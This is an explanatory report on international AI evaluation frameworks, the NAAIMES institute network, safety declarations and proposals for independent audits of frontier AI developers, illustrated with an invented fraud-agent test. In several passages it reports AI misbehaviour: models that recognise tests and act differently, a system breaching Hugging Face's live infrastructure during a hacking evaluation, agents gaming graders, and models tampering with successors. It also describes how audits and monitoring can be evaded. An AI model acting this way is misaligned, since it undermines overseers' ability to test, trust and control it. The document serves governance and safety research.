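# Shared evaluation frameworks and independent audits in international AI governance

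## What AI evaluations, audits and international declarations are

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest current level of capability. A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, train these models, and people almost everywhere use them. Since 2023 governments have met repeatedly to discuss the dangers, such as models helping with cyberattacks and weapons or escaping human control, and several of their joint statements promise better testing. In the most recent, the Paris Declaration of November 2026, nine governments and nine companies promised to build a common evaluation framework for frontier models. Such a framework is an agreement between countries on what to test and how to test, score and report it. They also endorsed checks by independent outsiders. None of these commitments is legally binding, and specialists disagree about how much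 of this can work.

### Evaluations and audits

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model or system can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. In an audit, an outside party checks a developer's systems, practices and claims against a stated standard, using evidence that may not be public. The developer is the organisation that trains the model.

An AI evaluation tests a model. For example, to find out whether a new model could help a criminal break into a hospital's network, an evaluator builds a mock network, gives the model a starting point inside it, and counts how often the model reaches the patient records. An audit examines whether the company that developed the model kept its promises. If the company said last year that it would run this test before every release and add safeguards if the model succeeded too often, the auditor asks whether staff ran the test, whether they ran it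 on the version that customers received, what the score was, and how managers responded.

An auditor may rerun the test, but the test and the audit can still have different results. A company can have a harmless model and fail its audit because nobody ran the tests on time. It can also keep every promise it made and still release something dangerous, if the promises were weak or the tests were poor. In *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (2026), Lee Tiedrich, a professor and consultant writing on the OECD's AI policy site, describes an "evaluation gap". Models often perform differently in the world than they did in the test, either because the score was inflated or because the test environment was unrealistic. An audit that relies on such a test will contain the same error.

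### Who tests frontier models now

Developers do most of the testing. They can test at any point in training and they decide what to publish, which is why outsiders want a check on them. A few non-profit evaluators, such as METR in California, test models by agreement with the developers.

Safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models. Britain launched the first around the Bletchley summit of November 2023, and ministers told Parliament that the institute would build public-sector capability for safety testing and research. Several institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names, including Britain's, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), and America's, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, the US standards agency. Canada's and Singapore's institutes still have "safety" in their names.

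In November 2024 ten governments linked their institutes in a network, according to NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024). The members were, and still are, the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, the European Union, Kenya, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia. The idea came from a statement of intent that leaders signed in Seoul six months earlier. Germany and Italy signed that statement but have no separate seats in the network, and Kenya is a member although it did not sign.

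The International Network of AI Safety Institutes changed its name in December 2025 to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement, with Britain as coordinator. The United States was the first chair. Members give different reasons for taking part. The British minister, Kanishka Narayan, spoke of public trust. NIST, in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), said that CAISI takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

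NAAIMES members compare methods, run some tests together and publish guidance, mainly for third-party evaluators. NAAIMES has no power over developers. Its members completed their first best-practice document in time for a meeting in Seoul in 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### Access, elicitation and thresholds

Black-box access means that a tester can send inputs to a model and read its outputs, much as a paying customer can. White-box access means that the tester can inspect the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and the activity inside the network as it produces an answer. When a model refuses a request, it can be hard to tell from the outputs alone whether it lacks the ability or is withholding it. A tester who has the weights can look for signs of the ability inside the model,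 or retrain the model to stop refusing and repeat the request. Some arrangements fall in between, for example when a developer lets testers query a version with its safeguards switched off. An auditor also needs the company's records and the chance to question its staff, which neither kind of access provides.

Elicitation is the effort, tools and prompting that testers use to bring out what a model can do. One tester might type a single question into a chat window, while another might spend weeks refining prompts, connect the model to software tools and let it try each task many times. Honest testers can therefore get very different scores for the same model. For example, if a model has a 10% chance of completing a task on any one attempt, a tester who allows one attempt will find, on average, a success rate of 10%. A tester who allows ten independent attempts, and counts the task as solved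 if any of them works, will find about 65%, because the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%.

The choice between best-case testing and testing under expected everyday use depends on the question. NAAIMES members accept both, as long as evaluators state the objective beforehand, according to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They have not settled how to test AI systems as opposed to models. A system is the model together with the instructions, tools, filters and other software around it, and it is usually what people use.

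A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model should trigger agreed safeguards or consultations. Setting one means naming a danger, choosing a test to represent it, fixing the score that counts as too high, and deciding what must happen when a model reaches that score. Weak elicitation undermines the threshold, since a model can score below it merely because testers did not try hard enough to bring out its abilities.

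Governments have identified dangers from AI but have not agreed on limits. In May 2024, ministers meeting in Seoul identified models that could meaningfully help non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. The ministers hoped to have proposals for thresholds ready before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In November 2026, the new Paris Declaration still contained no shared risk limits, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The thresholds in use are largely ones that developers wrote for themselves.

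### Declarations, treaties and laws

A declaration is a political statement by governments or companies that creates no duty enforceable in court. A signatory that ignores it may still be embarrassed or lose the goodwill of the other signatories.

A treaty is an agreement between states that binds them under international law, usually after each has ratified it at home. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires its member states to destroy their stocks of chemical weapons and admit inspectors from a permanent international organisation. But no world police force exists to compel a state that refuses to comply, and international courts can generally hear a case only if the states involved have accepted their jurisdiction.

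A domestic law binds people and companies within a state's jurisdiction, and a regulator or court can impose fines or order a company to stop. The EU's AI Act works similarly across all EU member states.

These differences matter for audits because the developers are companies. Many companies have signed declarations, but they do not become parties to treaties of this kind. A treaty requiring audits would normally apply to them only through the laws each government passed to implement it. Any duty on a developer to admit an auditor therefore depends on domestic law, a contract, or the developer's continued willingness.

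Drafters of declarations tend to choose verbs that don't require specific actions. The governments at Bletchley "resolve" to cooperate and "encourage" developers to be transparent about their plans. A government may still make a declaration's terms binding later by copying them into a law or into the conditions for public contracts.

### The declarations, 2023 to 2026

- Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023: 28 countries and the EU, with both the United States and China among them, agreed that frontier developers bear a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including through testing, as the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) records. Ten of those countries and the EU, without China, also joined leading AI companies in a side statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023).

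- Seoul, 21–22 May 2024: ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement that supports external evaluations; both are in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, under the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which further organisations joined by February 2025.

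- Paris, February 2025: 58 countries, the EU and the African Union signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and the United Kingdom refused, Business Standard reported.

- New Delhi, 18–19 February 2026: the fourth summit in the series, and the first in the Global South, as Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, noted, ended with a declaration of principles that CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes as voluntary. The count of endorsements stood at 88 countries and international organisations in News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) and at 91 in Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*.

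- 21 September 2026: leaders and ministers from 20 countries, together with the president of the European Commission, issued the statement that the office of the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), asking for mandatory testing before release and for states to explore a new international institution. The count had reached 21 countries a day later, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

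- Paris, 9 November 2026: governments and companies signed the Paris Declaration, also known as the Paris Call, which promises a common evaluation framework and supports independent evaluation. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

The official copies of the last text differ slightly in the parties they list and in their wording. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states, ten companies and four civil-society groups. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out one company, Sakana AI, and the civil-society groups. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian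 copy does not.

Support seems to fall as the promises become more specific. About ninety countries and organisations endorsed voluntary principles in New Delhi, while nine states had signed the Paris Declaration by the day after its launch. This comparison is rough, because New Delhi was a full summit and the Paris text remains open to new signatories. The Paris signatories also name NAAIMES as a body that can help make results comparable, but only four of its ten members (Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom) appear on the Dutch list of signatories.

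### Why countries want shared testing

Frontier models "transcend national borders in their development, deployment and impact", as the Paris signatories put it. A company can train a model in California and offer it in Nairobi on the same day. If the model is dangerous, people in Kenya bear part of the risk, whether or not anyone there has tested it.

Most states cannot test AI systems themselves. NAAIMES covers 35 of the 193 UN members, counting all 27 EU countries. Some states outside the network, including China and India, have institutes or similar bodies of their own, but the great majority depend on what others choose to tell them. The leaders who signed the September call asked that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. Even the better-equipped institutes have to limit what they test. INESIA, the French member of NAAIMES, has published advice on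 what to test first when time, computing power, access and expertise are short.

Repeating tests also costs money, because each institute needs its own specialists and equipment, and the developer has to deal with each institute separately. When the network began, its founders wanted to "harmonize approaches and minimize duplication of resources". Tiedrich adds that better evaluation could lower the cost of operating AI and make trustworthy products cheaper, even if some countries make testing compulsory and others leave it voluntary. Some duplication is worth paying for, because a second team can catch the first team's mistakes. Countries can save more if they are willing to rely on each other's results.

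Three questions are disputed. The first is whether scores from different countries' institutes are comparable. The second is whether auditors can see enough of a developer's models and records while staying independent of the company that gives them access. The third is whether anyone can enforce a declaration against a government or company that no longer wants to follow it.

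## The case for a common testing method agreed by public institutes

Countries that disagree about how to regulate AI can still agree on how to measure it. People who hold this view, many of whom work in or with the safety institutes, want agreement on measurement first because much else in AI governance relies on test results. A legal limit on dangerous abilities, for example, is hard to apply if two competent laboratories test the same model and disagree about whether it exceeds the limit.

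Tiedrich makes the political argument in *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*. The EU and China both regulate AI, in different ways, while the United States and some other countries prefer policies they expect to help innovation. Yet experts and officials in these places increasingly accept that the evaluation gap exists and needs closing. Tiedrich expects better tests to reduce policymakers' uncertainty, so that they can make decisions faster, whatever kind of policy they favour.

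The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) is some evidence that governments can use the same testing guidance to support either a law or voluntary standards. The EU and the United States both belong to the network, which issued *Best Practice* in 2026. A footnote in that guidance points out that the EU's Code of Practice, which is linked to its AI Act, requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told CAISI to write guidelines on AI security and help industry develop voluntary standards, and NIST presents CAISI's work in the network as part of that task.

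*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) extends the argument to rivals. Casper and Mindermann were lead writers for more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, who took part in a personal capacity and included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. The paper compares AI companies to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but work together on safety information and standards. It argues that AI companies can cooperate in a similar way on certain risk evaluations, because a company gives up little by sharing them and every company suffers if an accident turns the public against AI. China is outside NAAIMES, so agreement among individual Chinese and Western researchers is useful, though it commits none of their employers.

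In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) reach a similar position. Two of them work at institutions in Beijing and the third at Cambridge. They warn that testers can reach different conclusions about the same model if they use different risk classifications, benchmarks and attack exercises. They want countries to start by exchanging methods and testing together, and only later to explore recognising each other's results.

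### What NAAIMES members have agreed

Members met in San Diego in December 2025 and published eight points of agreement in February 2026. According to AISI's list, evaluators should state what they want to find out before they test, and describe their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work. They should test under conditions that suit the question, estimate their uncertainty, and check the quality of their results even when money is short, for instance by reading transcripts of what the model did. Reports should describe each evaluation separately, with a main finding that a policymaker can understand. Evaluators should also consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently from place to place.

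Few evaluators would object to any of these eight points. But two teams could follow them all and still choose different tasks, levels of effort and scoring methods, so the points alone do not make scores comparable.

Members did not settle the harder questions, including whether evaluators should use risk models, which are explicit accounts of how the ability under test could lead to harm. A good risk model ties a test to a concrete scenario, but people at the meeting noted that some evaluations, such as public benchmarks, aren't meant to measure risk. Members also left open how to test AI systems and not only models, what to test first on a limited budget, which details to keep secret, and how flexible report templates should be. By July 2026, Singapore's institute had published its own answer on testing systems, Canada's on secrecy and France's on priorities.

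The July guidance is more practical than the February list. NAAIMES wrote it for third-party evaluators who run existing tests and have software, often another language model, grade the answers. It covers choosing a test, dividing up the questions, tuning prompts, keeping logs and finding bugs. But its scope is narrow, since members left out AI agents, attempts to break safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, studies of how much it helps a human user, and the interpretation of results. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and many of the worrying scenarios involve one. AISI says members will give agents particular attention in their next round of work.

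### What to test, and why

A common framework needs about a dozen interdependent components. Suppose institutes in two countries want to know whether an AI agent can commit fraud. They plan to run the same test separately and compare the results. The test and its numbers are invented.

The institutes begin by writing down the test's purpose. Otherwise, readers will treat the score as the answer to whatever question they already had. A test of whether an agent can defraud a company does not show whether the agent would do so unprompted, or whether the developer's filters would stop it. NAAIMES members agree on this step, and their guidance asks evaluators to define the ability precisely, list what they exclude and explain why the tasks represent it. AISI reports that the French institute, INESIA, advises evaluators to start from the decision the test will inform and ask which results would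 change the next step. The two institutes choose a narrow question, which is whether the agent, with its safeguards off and no human help, can trick the accounts department of a mid-sized company into paying a false invoice. Each government will use the answer to decide whether to ask the developer for stronger safeguards before release.

Institutes also have to agree on which risks to test for, including whether fraud is one of them. Without a shared list, one country can test for bioweapons and another for fraud, and both can announce that the model passed. The EU's Code of Practice names four categories of risk, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre gives as cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Fraud would have to go under cyber offence or manipulation, if it fits at all. Qiao and colleagues use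 five broader areas, including misuse and crime, and name fraud among the subjects countries could cooperate on first. The main countries have not all agreed on a single list, and the NAAIMES guidance does not supply one.

A risk model then connects the ability to the harm. In this case the agent has to find out whom the company pays, write to an accounts clerk as though it were that supplier, answer the clerk's questions, get the clerk to change the bank details on file, and collect the money. Without this list of steps, one institute might ask the model for a convincing email and grade the prose, while the other tested the whole exchange. Both would publish a "fraud score", and the same model could get nearly full marks on the first test and nearly zero on the second. The two institutes decide to test the three middle steps. Their report has to say that they assume a criminal can do the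 first step with public information, and that they left out the last because it depends on the banks' own checks.

Risk models are among the questions that NAAIMES members left open. The EU does require them from companies that sign its Code, but Jan and Charbel's *A call for better risk modelling* argues that even the best current methods have severe flaws. The preliminary report of the UN's scientific panel on AI also described methods for mapping risks as thin, according to IDinsight's *Governing AI* (2026).

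### Tasks, effort and scoring

Shared test tasks are the most obvious component, and public benchmarks supply thousands of them, but they are of limited use for testing whole systems. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a pilot that matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, in Singapore and eight other places. The foundation's *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025) reports that participants most often relied on test data specific to the application and rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check for unsafe content in applications open to the public. A common framework therefore has to include instructions for writing new tasks as well as a set of finished ones.

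For the fraud test, the institutes write 200 scenarios together, in both countries' languages. Each contains a fictional company, a supplier, a clerk, some past correspondence and a working copy of a bookkeeping program. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) recommends similarly realistic tests that give the system the same tools, filters and memory it would have in use, and that cover easy, hard and unusual cases.

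If the scenarios leak, a developer may train the next model on them, even by accident, and the score will then reflect memory. Testers sometimes put unique strings of text in published tests so that they can detect this later, but it is difficult to keep anything public out of training data. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's institute on the website of ISED, the Canadian industry ministry, proposes that evaluators always withhold some questions. It adds that only withholding a large proportion would reduce the problem substantially, because developers can generate training data that imitates the public questions. Evaluators still disagree about how much to withhold. The two institutes keep their 200 scenarios secret and publish three samples that were written separately.

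The institutes also have to hold back some scenarios for the final score. Testers who adjust their prompts on the same questions they use for the final score will get an inflated result, which the NAAIMES guidance describes as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a rule of thumb, it recommends three separate sets: a handful of questions for exploring, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. The institutes set aside 4 scenarios for exploring, 146 for tuning and 50 for the final score, and nobody looks at the 50 until tuning ends.

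NAAIMES members have set out how to do elicitation and what records to keep, but not how much elicitation is enough. Without a minimum, an institute that has a small budget or wants a reassuring result can stop early and report that the model is incapable. The Joint Research Centre's *New paper in Science* (2026) introduces research on this problem that the EU's AI Office co-wrote, and acknowledges that deciding how much testing is enough "is not straightforward". The NAAIMES guidance also leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test are good practice. The fraud testers therefore set their own rule that each team will try at least 20 set-ups of prompts and tools on the tuning scenarios, and continue until five changes in a row bring no improvement. Both teams give the agent the same computing budget per attempt. Even then, as Casper and Mindermann point out, the worst behaviour that testers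 find is only a lower bound on what the model could do.

The two teams may end up with different prompts. NAAIMES members accept this when the aim is to find out what a model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. But their guidance requires evaluators to score all outputs by the same criteria and with the same graders.

The main score in the fraud test comes from a program that checks whether the bookkeeping system sent a payment to the agent's account. The institutes also record earlier milestones (the clerk replied, the clerk changed the bank details) to distinguish an agent that fails at the last step from one that never gets started. The Singapore institute recommends partial scores like these for agents, and also recommends comparing what the agent did with what it reported doing.

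The teams also need the same rule for scoring repeated attempts. Suppose the agent succeeds in 30% of attempts at every scenario, and each team makes five independent attempts per scenario. A team that counts a scenario as a success when at least three attempts work will report a success rate of about 16%, while a team that requires only one will report about 83%. The institutes choose at least three out of five because they want to know whether a criminal could rely on the agent.

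The clerk in each scenario is also a language model, and a gullible clerk will make any agent look dangerous. Both teams therefore use the same version of the clerk, after comparing its replies with those of real accounts staff in a sample of the scenarios. NAAIMES members agree that evaluators should compare automated grading with human judgement on a representative sample, and read transcripts for signs of cheating. For example, an agent with access to the company's files might alter the ledger directly and get full marks without deceiving anyone.

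Reading transcripts may also show whether the agent has recognised the test. According to Casper and Mindermann, some models now behave differently when they detect a test, and for this reason Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, concluded that its tests of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 could not give reliable evidence of alignment. The NAAIMES guidance asks evaluators to report any remarks by the model that suggest it has recognised the test, and warns that the absence of such remarks proves little. There is no agreed way to correct a score when a model has recognised the test.

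### Uncertainty and reporting

Suppose the agent succeeds in 20 of the 50 final scenarios, or 40%. With so few scenarios, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 54%. This interval estimates how the agent would do on other scenarios of the same kind. To halve its width, the institutes would need roughly four times as many scenarios. If officials see only the scores, they may give too much weight to small differences. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly, with an interval of 74% to 89%. If another model gets 87, there may be no statistical reason to think it better. NAAIMES members agree that evaluators should report uncertainty, and the July guidance lists several acceptable ways to do so.

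A standard report format lets readers find these facts. If one institute leaves out its computing budget and another leaves out the model's version, nobody can tell why their scores differ. There is much agreement on what a report should contain. Casper and Mindermann list the system version, the environment, the task, the elicitation procedure, the criteria for success, and the assumptions that link the observed behaviour to a risk. Canada's institute adds conflicts of interest, including any relationship between the evaluator and the developer. CAISI has published a template, but NAAIMES members have not agreed on a common one. Canada's institute worries that a rigid format would encourage developers to optimise for it.

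Following the Canadian proposal, the fraud testers will need three versions of their report for different audiences. The public version gives the purpose, the score with its interval, and a general description of the scenarios. Other governments and trusted institutes receive more sensitive details under suitable controls. The developer gets the findings it needs to fix the problem, including the messages that worked, which criminals could use if they were published.

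A shared repository would hold the scenarios, code, scoring rules and logs. Without one, a third country that wants to run the fraud test has to rebuild it from the report, and will probably build something slightly different. One team might also correct an error that remains in another team's copy. NAAIMES members agree on the record-keeping that a repository would require: full logs, the exact version of the test and the model, and every setting. They also recommend common testing software, such as Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, which include many public benchmarks. Secret tests are riskier to share because every additional copy makes a leak more likely. Qiao and colleagues propose jointly developed benchmarks and datasets, and Canada's institute thinks NAAIMES members are well placed to keep hidden questions, but there is no agreement on who would hold the secret tests or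 who could see them.

### Facilities, retesting and thresholds

Testing an AI system for dangerous abilities can cause harm. In the summer of 2026, a system using OpenAI's models found a security loophole during an evaluation of its hacking skills and got into the live infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI connected the incident to its own testing, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI systems are getting more powerful*. A careless fraud test could similarly result in an agent sending invoices to real companies. The institutes run their fraud tests on a closed network with a mock mail server, a mock bank and no internet connection.

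Secure facilities also protect the developer's model from the institute and the institute's test questions from the developer. Casper and Mindermann describe an ideal in which the evaluator cannot directly access the model's parameters and the developer cannot learn which tests the evaluator ran. They think secure outside testing is technically possible, but find that practice lags behind. MLex's *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity, AI sets out model evaluations* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the European Commission announced a plan to build an EU capacity for evaluating advanced models, with secure testing environments. NAAIMES members advise isolating test environments carefully, but they have no common standard that would let one country certify another's facility.

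Results also go out of date. Developers update models, connect them to new tools and change their filters, so a test from March may describe a system that nobody uses in September. Even an unchanged model can perform differently across providers, because some run compressed versions to save money. Under the NAAIMES guidance, evaluators should record the version and provider, and investigate if their scores differ substantially from the developer's. The guidance has no rule about when to test again. Qiao and colleagues propose a review after every major update and a retest after the developer has tried to fix a problem. For the fraud test, the institutes agree to rerun 20 of the tuning scenarios after each new version or tool. If the score rises by more than ten percentage points, they repeat the whole test with a fresh set of final scenarios.

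The two institutes still need a threshold. Without one, they can agree that the agent succeeds 40% of the time while one government calls this alarming and the other tolerable. The Singapore AI Safety Institute suggests two ways to set a limit when no universal standard exists. Evaluators can name failures that are unacceptable however well the system does otherwise, or they can compare the system with something familiar, such as its previous version or a human doing the same job. Comparison suits fraud better, because companies already deal with human fraudsters. The two institutes ask experienced fraud investigators to play the attacker in the same 50 scenarios, and the investigators succeed in half.

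The agent's estimated score of 40% is below the human level of 50%, but its interval reaches 54%, and the investigators' result is uncertain too. The institutes therefore have to decide in advance whether the estimate must exceed the threshold or only the top of the interval. Otherwise, two countries with identical tests and results could disagree about whether this agent qualifies. A cautious government would choose the second rule, and this agent would then trigger consultations.

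Thresholds are the component with the least agreement. Casper and Mindermann suggest that even competitors might gain by cooperating on carefully defined risk thresholds, but they also list practical thresholds among the subjects that still need research.

### Whether agreement on method delays decisions

Critics of this approach think that work on method can replace decisions. Governments can spend years improving tests and cite every unsolved problem as a reason to wait, while developers continue to release models. Some evidence supports this criticism. Governments have still not agreed on the thresholds that ministers discussed in Seoul, while their institutes have concentrated on measurement and left the interpretation of results out of their first guidance. IDinsight reports that the UN's scientific panel also found little guidance on making decisions under uncertainty.

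Governments also seem better prepared to discuss tests than to act on them. Qiao and colleagues used public information and their own criteria to rate 24 countries on 22 indicators. More than half had fairly stable arrangements for taking part in international mechanisms and sharing evaluation protocols. Only about a fifth had similar arrangements for reducing risks and controlling deployment, a category that includes powers to approve or suspend a system.

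Casper and Mindermann concede that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better ones will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. They also note that some companies revised their safety frameworks after models crossed earlier risk thresholds, which better measurement would not have stopped.

Defenders reply that governments cannot enforce a limit they cannot measure. If a government blocked the fraud agent today, the developer could produce its own test with a lower score, and a court would have no agreed way to choose between the two results. Tiedrich's argument also applies, since officials who trust the evidence have less reason to delay. The institutes are mostly technical bodies that cannot impose limits on developers, so stopping their work on scoring would not make ministers agree on thresholds any sooner.

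The reply is convincing about the value of the work, but it doesn't answer the complaint about delay. Neither the February consensus nor the July guidance obliges a government to act on a bad result or sets a date for deciding what counts as one. Preregistration, which NAAIMES members already recommend, offers a partial remedy. Researchers who preregister a study settle their aims and methods before they collect any data. Governments could also settle in advance how they will respond to a bad result. Before the fraud test begins, one country might commit to suspending the agent's release if the result crosses its limit, and the other to publishing the result and asking the developer for a plan. The two countries would still regulate differently, but each would have to choose its limit before seeing the score.

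## The case for independent auditors with access inside AI companies

The fraud test would show how often an agent can trick an accounts clerk, but not whether the agent's developer already uses it internally with fewer safeguards, how easily a thief could copy its weights, or whether managers overruled staff who wanted to delay the release. Many evaluators and governance researchers think these facts matter as much as the model's abilities. They want independent auditors to work inside AI companies, read records the public cannot see, and question staff.

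### What outside testing misses

Outside evaluators have usually tested a model shortly before its release, with black-box access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes gaps in this approach. A model whose goals differ from its developer's could do harm inside the company long before customers can use it, for example by tampering with its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring software covers every copy of the model. Some models also now recognise when they are being tested.

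The break-in at Hugging Face began during OpenAI's internal testing, so an evaluation of the finished product would have come too late. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) add that developers increasingly use their most capable models for their own research. They recommend embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators get access like that of employees, typically while working in the company's offices. Inspectors in banking and nuclear power already work on site. METR has tried embedded assessment for three weeks at Anthropic and, with the research group Redwood Research, for six days at OpenAI.

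*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) set out a more general argument in January, before the Hugging Face incident. Some of its 48 authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators that could expect to do such audits. The paper warns that an auditor can correctly assess the thing examined and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company.

A developer keeps many versions of its models, so a good result for its famous chatbot is weak evidence about a research version with wider permissions. A model may refuse a harmful request in a chat window but contribute to the same harm when other software links many small steps together. A company may also protect its public service well but leave the stored weights exposed, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards.

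For these reasons, the authors want auditors to examine a company's models, computing hardware and management together. Hardware records can reveal a large undisclosed training run. Knowing who wrote a safety document, and under what pressure, helps an auditor decide how far to trust it.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as outsiders verifying a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors need "deep, secure access to non-public information" for both tasks. A test by someone with only public access does not qualify, and neither does a review by the company's own audit department. They don't think companies could replace audits by publishing everything, because some details would help criminals or competitors and many need an expert to interpret them.

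The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and harms that arise from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. They would not cover broad social changes, such as AI's effects on the economy or people's skills.

Because audits can differ greatly in depth, the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level describes how confident the auditor is in the conclusion, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could report with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. The authors describe their cost estimates as loose and very uncertain.

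| Level | Duration | What auditors can use | Estimated cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a system, with some filters switched off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Partial access to the inside of important systems; safety documents, decision records and computing records; interviews across departments | $1 million or more |
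| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | White-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, and several audit teams chosen independently | Several million dollars a year |

A hypothetical example can illustrate the differences. A developer promises that software monitors every AI agent its staff use and that a person reviews every serious alert within 24 hours.

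In an AAL-1 audit, the auditor reads the monitoring policy, interviews the manager in charge and tests the safeguards on one system. The auditor would find a glaring problem, such as a policy that nobody is assigned to carry out. But the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value, and would probably miss staff who ignore the policy or an agent that nobody mentioned.

At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on direct evidence. They pull records of past alerts, repeat some of the company's tests, and confirm that the model they're examining is the one in use. They can catch sloppy work and cherry-picked results in the areas they sample, but they still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

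An AAL-3 team would monitor incoming alerts over several years and could investigate suspicions in any department. Most concealment would fail, though a company might still tamper with the monitoring tools without being caught. An AAL-4 team would assume the company will cheat if it can. It would inspect data centres at short notice, destroy samples of hardware to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers.

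The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general. This level matches the best existing practice, and the authors count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first examples. They concede that such a light check would not count as an audit in some other industries, but think it provides meaningful evidence beyond a company's self-assessment.

They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. A developer might belong to this group if, within the past year, it had produced a system no more than three months behind the best in the world. People understand the newest abilities least, so mistakes about them are likely to be more serious. AAL-2 also seemed achievable. It needed better protection for trade secrets and more standard methods, and the authors expected both by the middle of 2026. They judged AAL-3 very difficult at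 the time and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought both might be ready during 2027 if investment began soon.

The paper links AAL-4 to treaties because rival states have reason to expect cheating. If the United States and China agreed on basic safety rules, each would worry that the other was secretly training a forbidden model. A very sceptical government would not rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes were that high. Arms-control inspectors face the same problem, and the paper borrows their standard that a conclusion must hold even if a well-funded opponent tries hard to evade the checks. It calls this "treaty-grade" confirmation and adds that governments might eventually need it for domestic regulation too.

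This standard is hard to reach because the auditor has to show that nothing is missing. For example, someone could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Compute accounting, which tracks what a company's chips have been doing, is a partial answer. If the chips could have performed 100 units of work in a year and the company can prove what 97 of those units were for, a hidden training run on those chips cannot have used more than 3 units. The calculation fails if the company has chips that the auditors don't know about.

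Inspectors may also need information that a company or government has good reason to keep secret. Cryptographers have developed zero-knowledge proofs, which could let a developer prove a statement about private data without revealing the data. These are still too demanding for practical use on frontier models. Anthropic and Britain's AISI have tried secure hardware that hides the model from the tester and the test from the developer, but only on small systems that customers do not use.

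### An audit from start to finish

Frontier AI auditing has no settled procedure yet, but the main proposals share most of their steps. We can again use the invented developer with its two promises as an example, this time in an AAL-2 audit.

The auditor and the company first sign a contract that sets the scope, the standard and the assurance level. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes basing the audit on safety claims that an outsider can verify or falsify. The two monitoring promises are specific enough for this, unlike a claim to "take safety seriously". The standard can be a law, industry practice or the company's own policy. Laws are often little help because most existing ones require a company to have a safety policy but set few requirements for its contents. In this case the auditors use the company's policy. They also write down in advance that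 any unmonitored agent system, or a rate of late reviews above 5%, will count as failure. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to widen the scope if they discover something unexpected.

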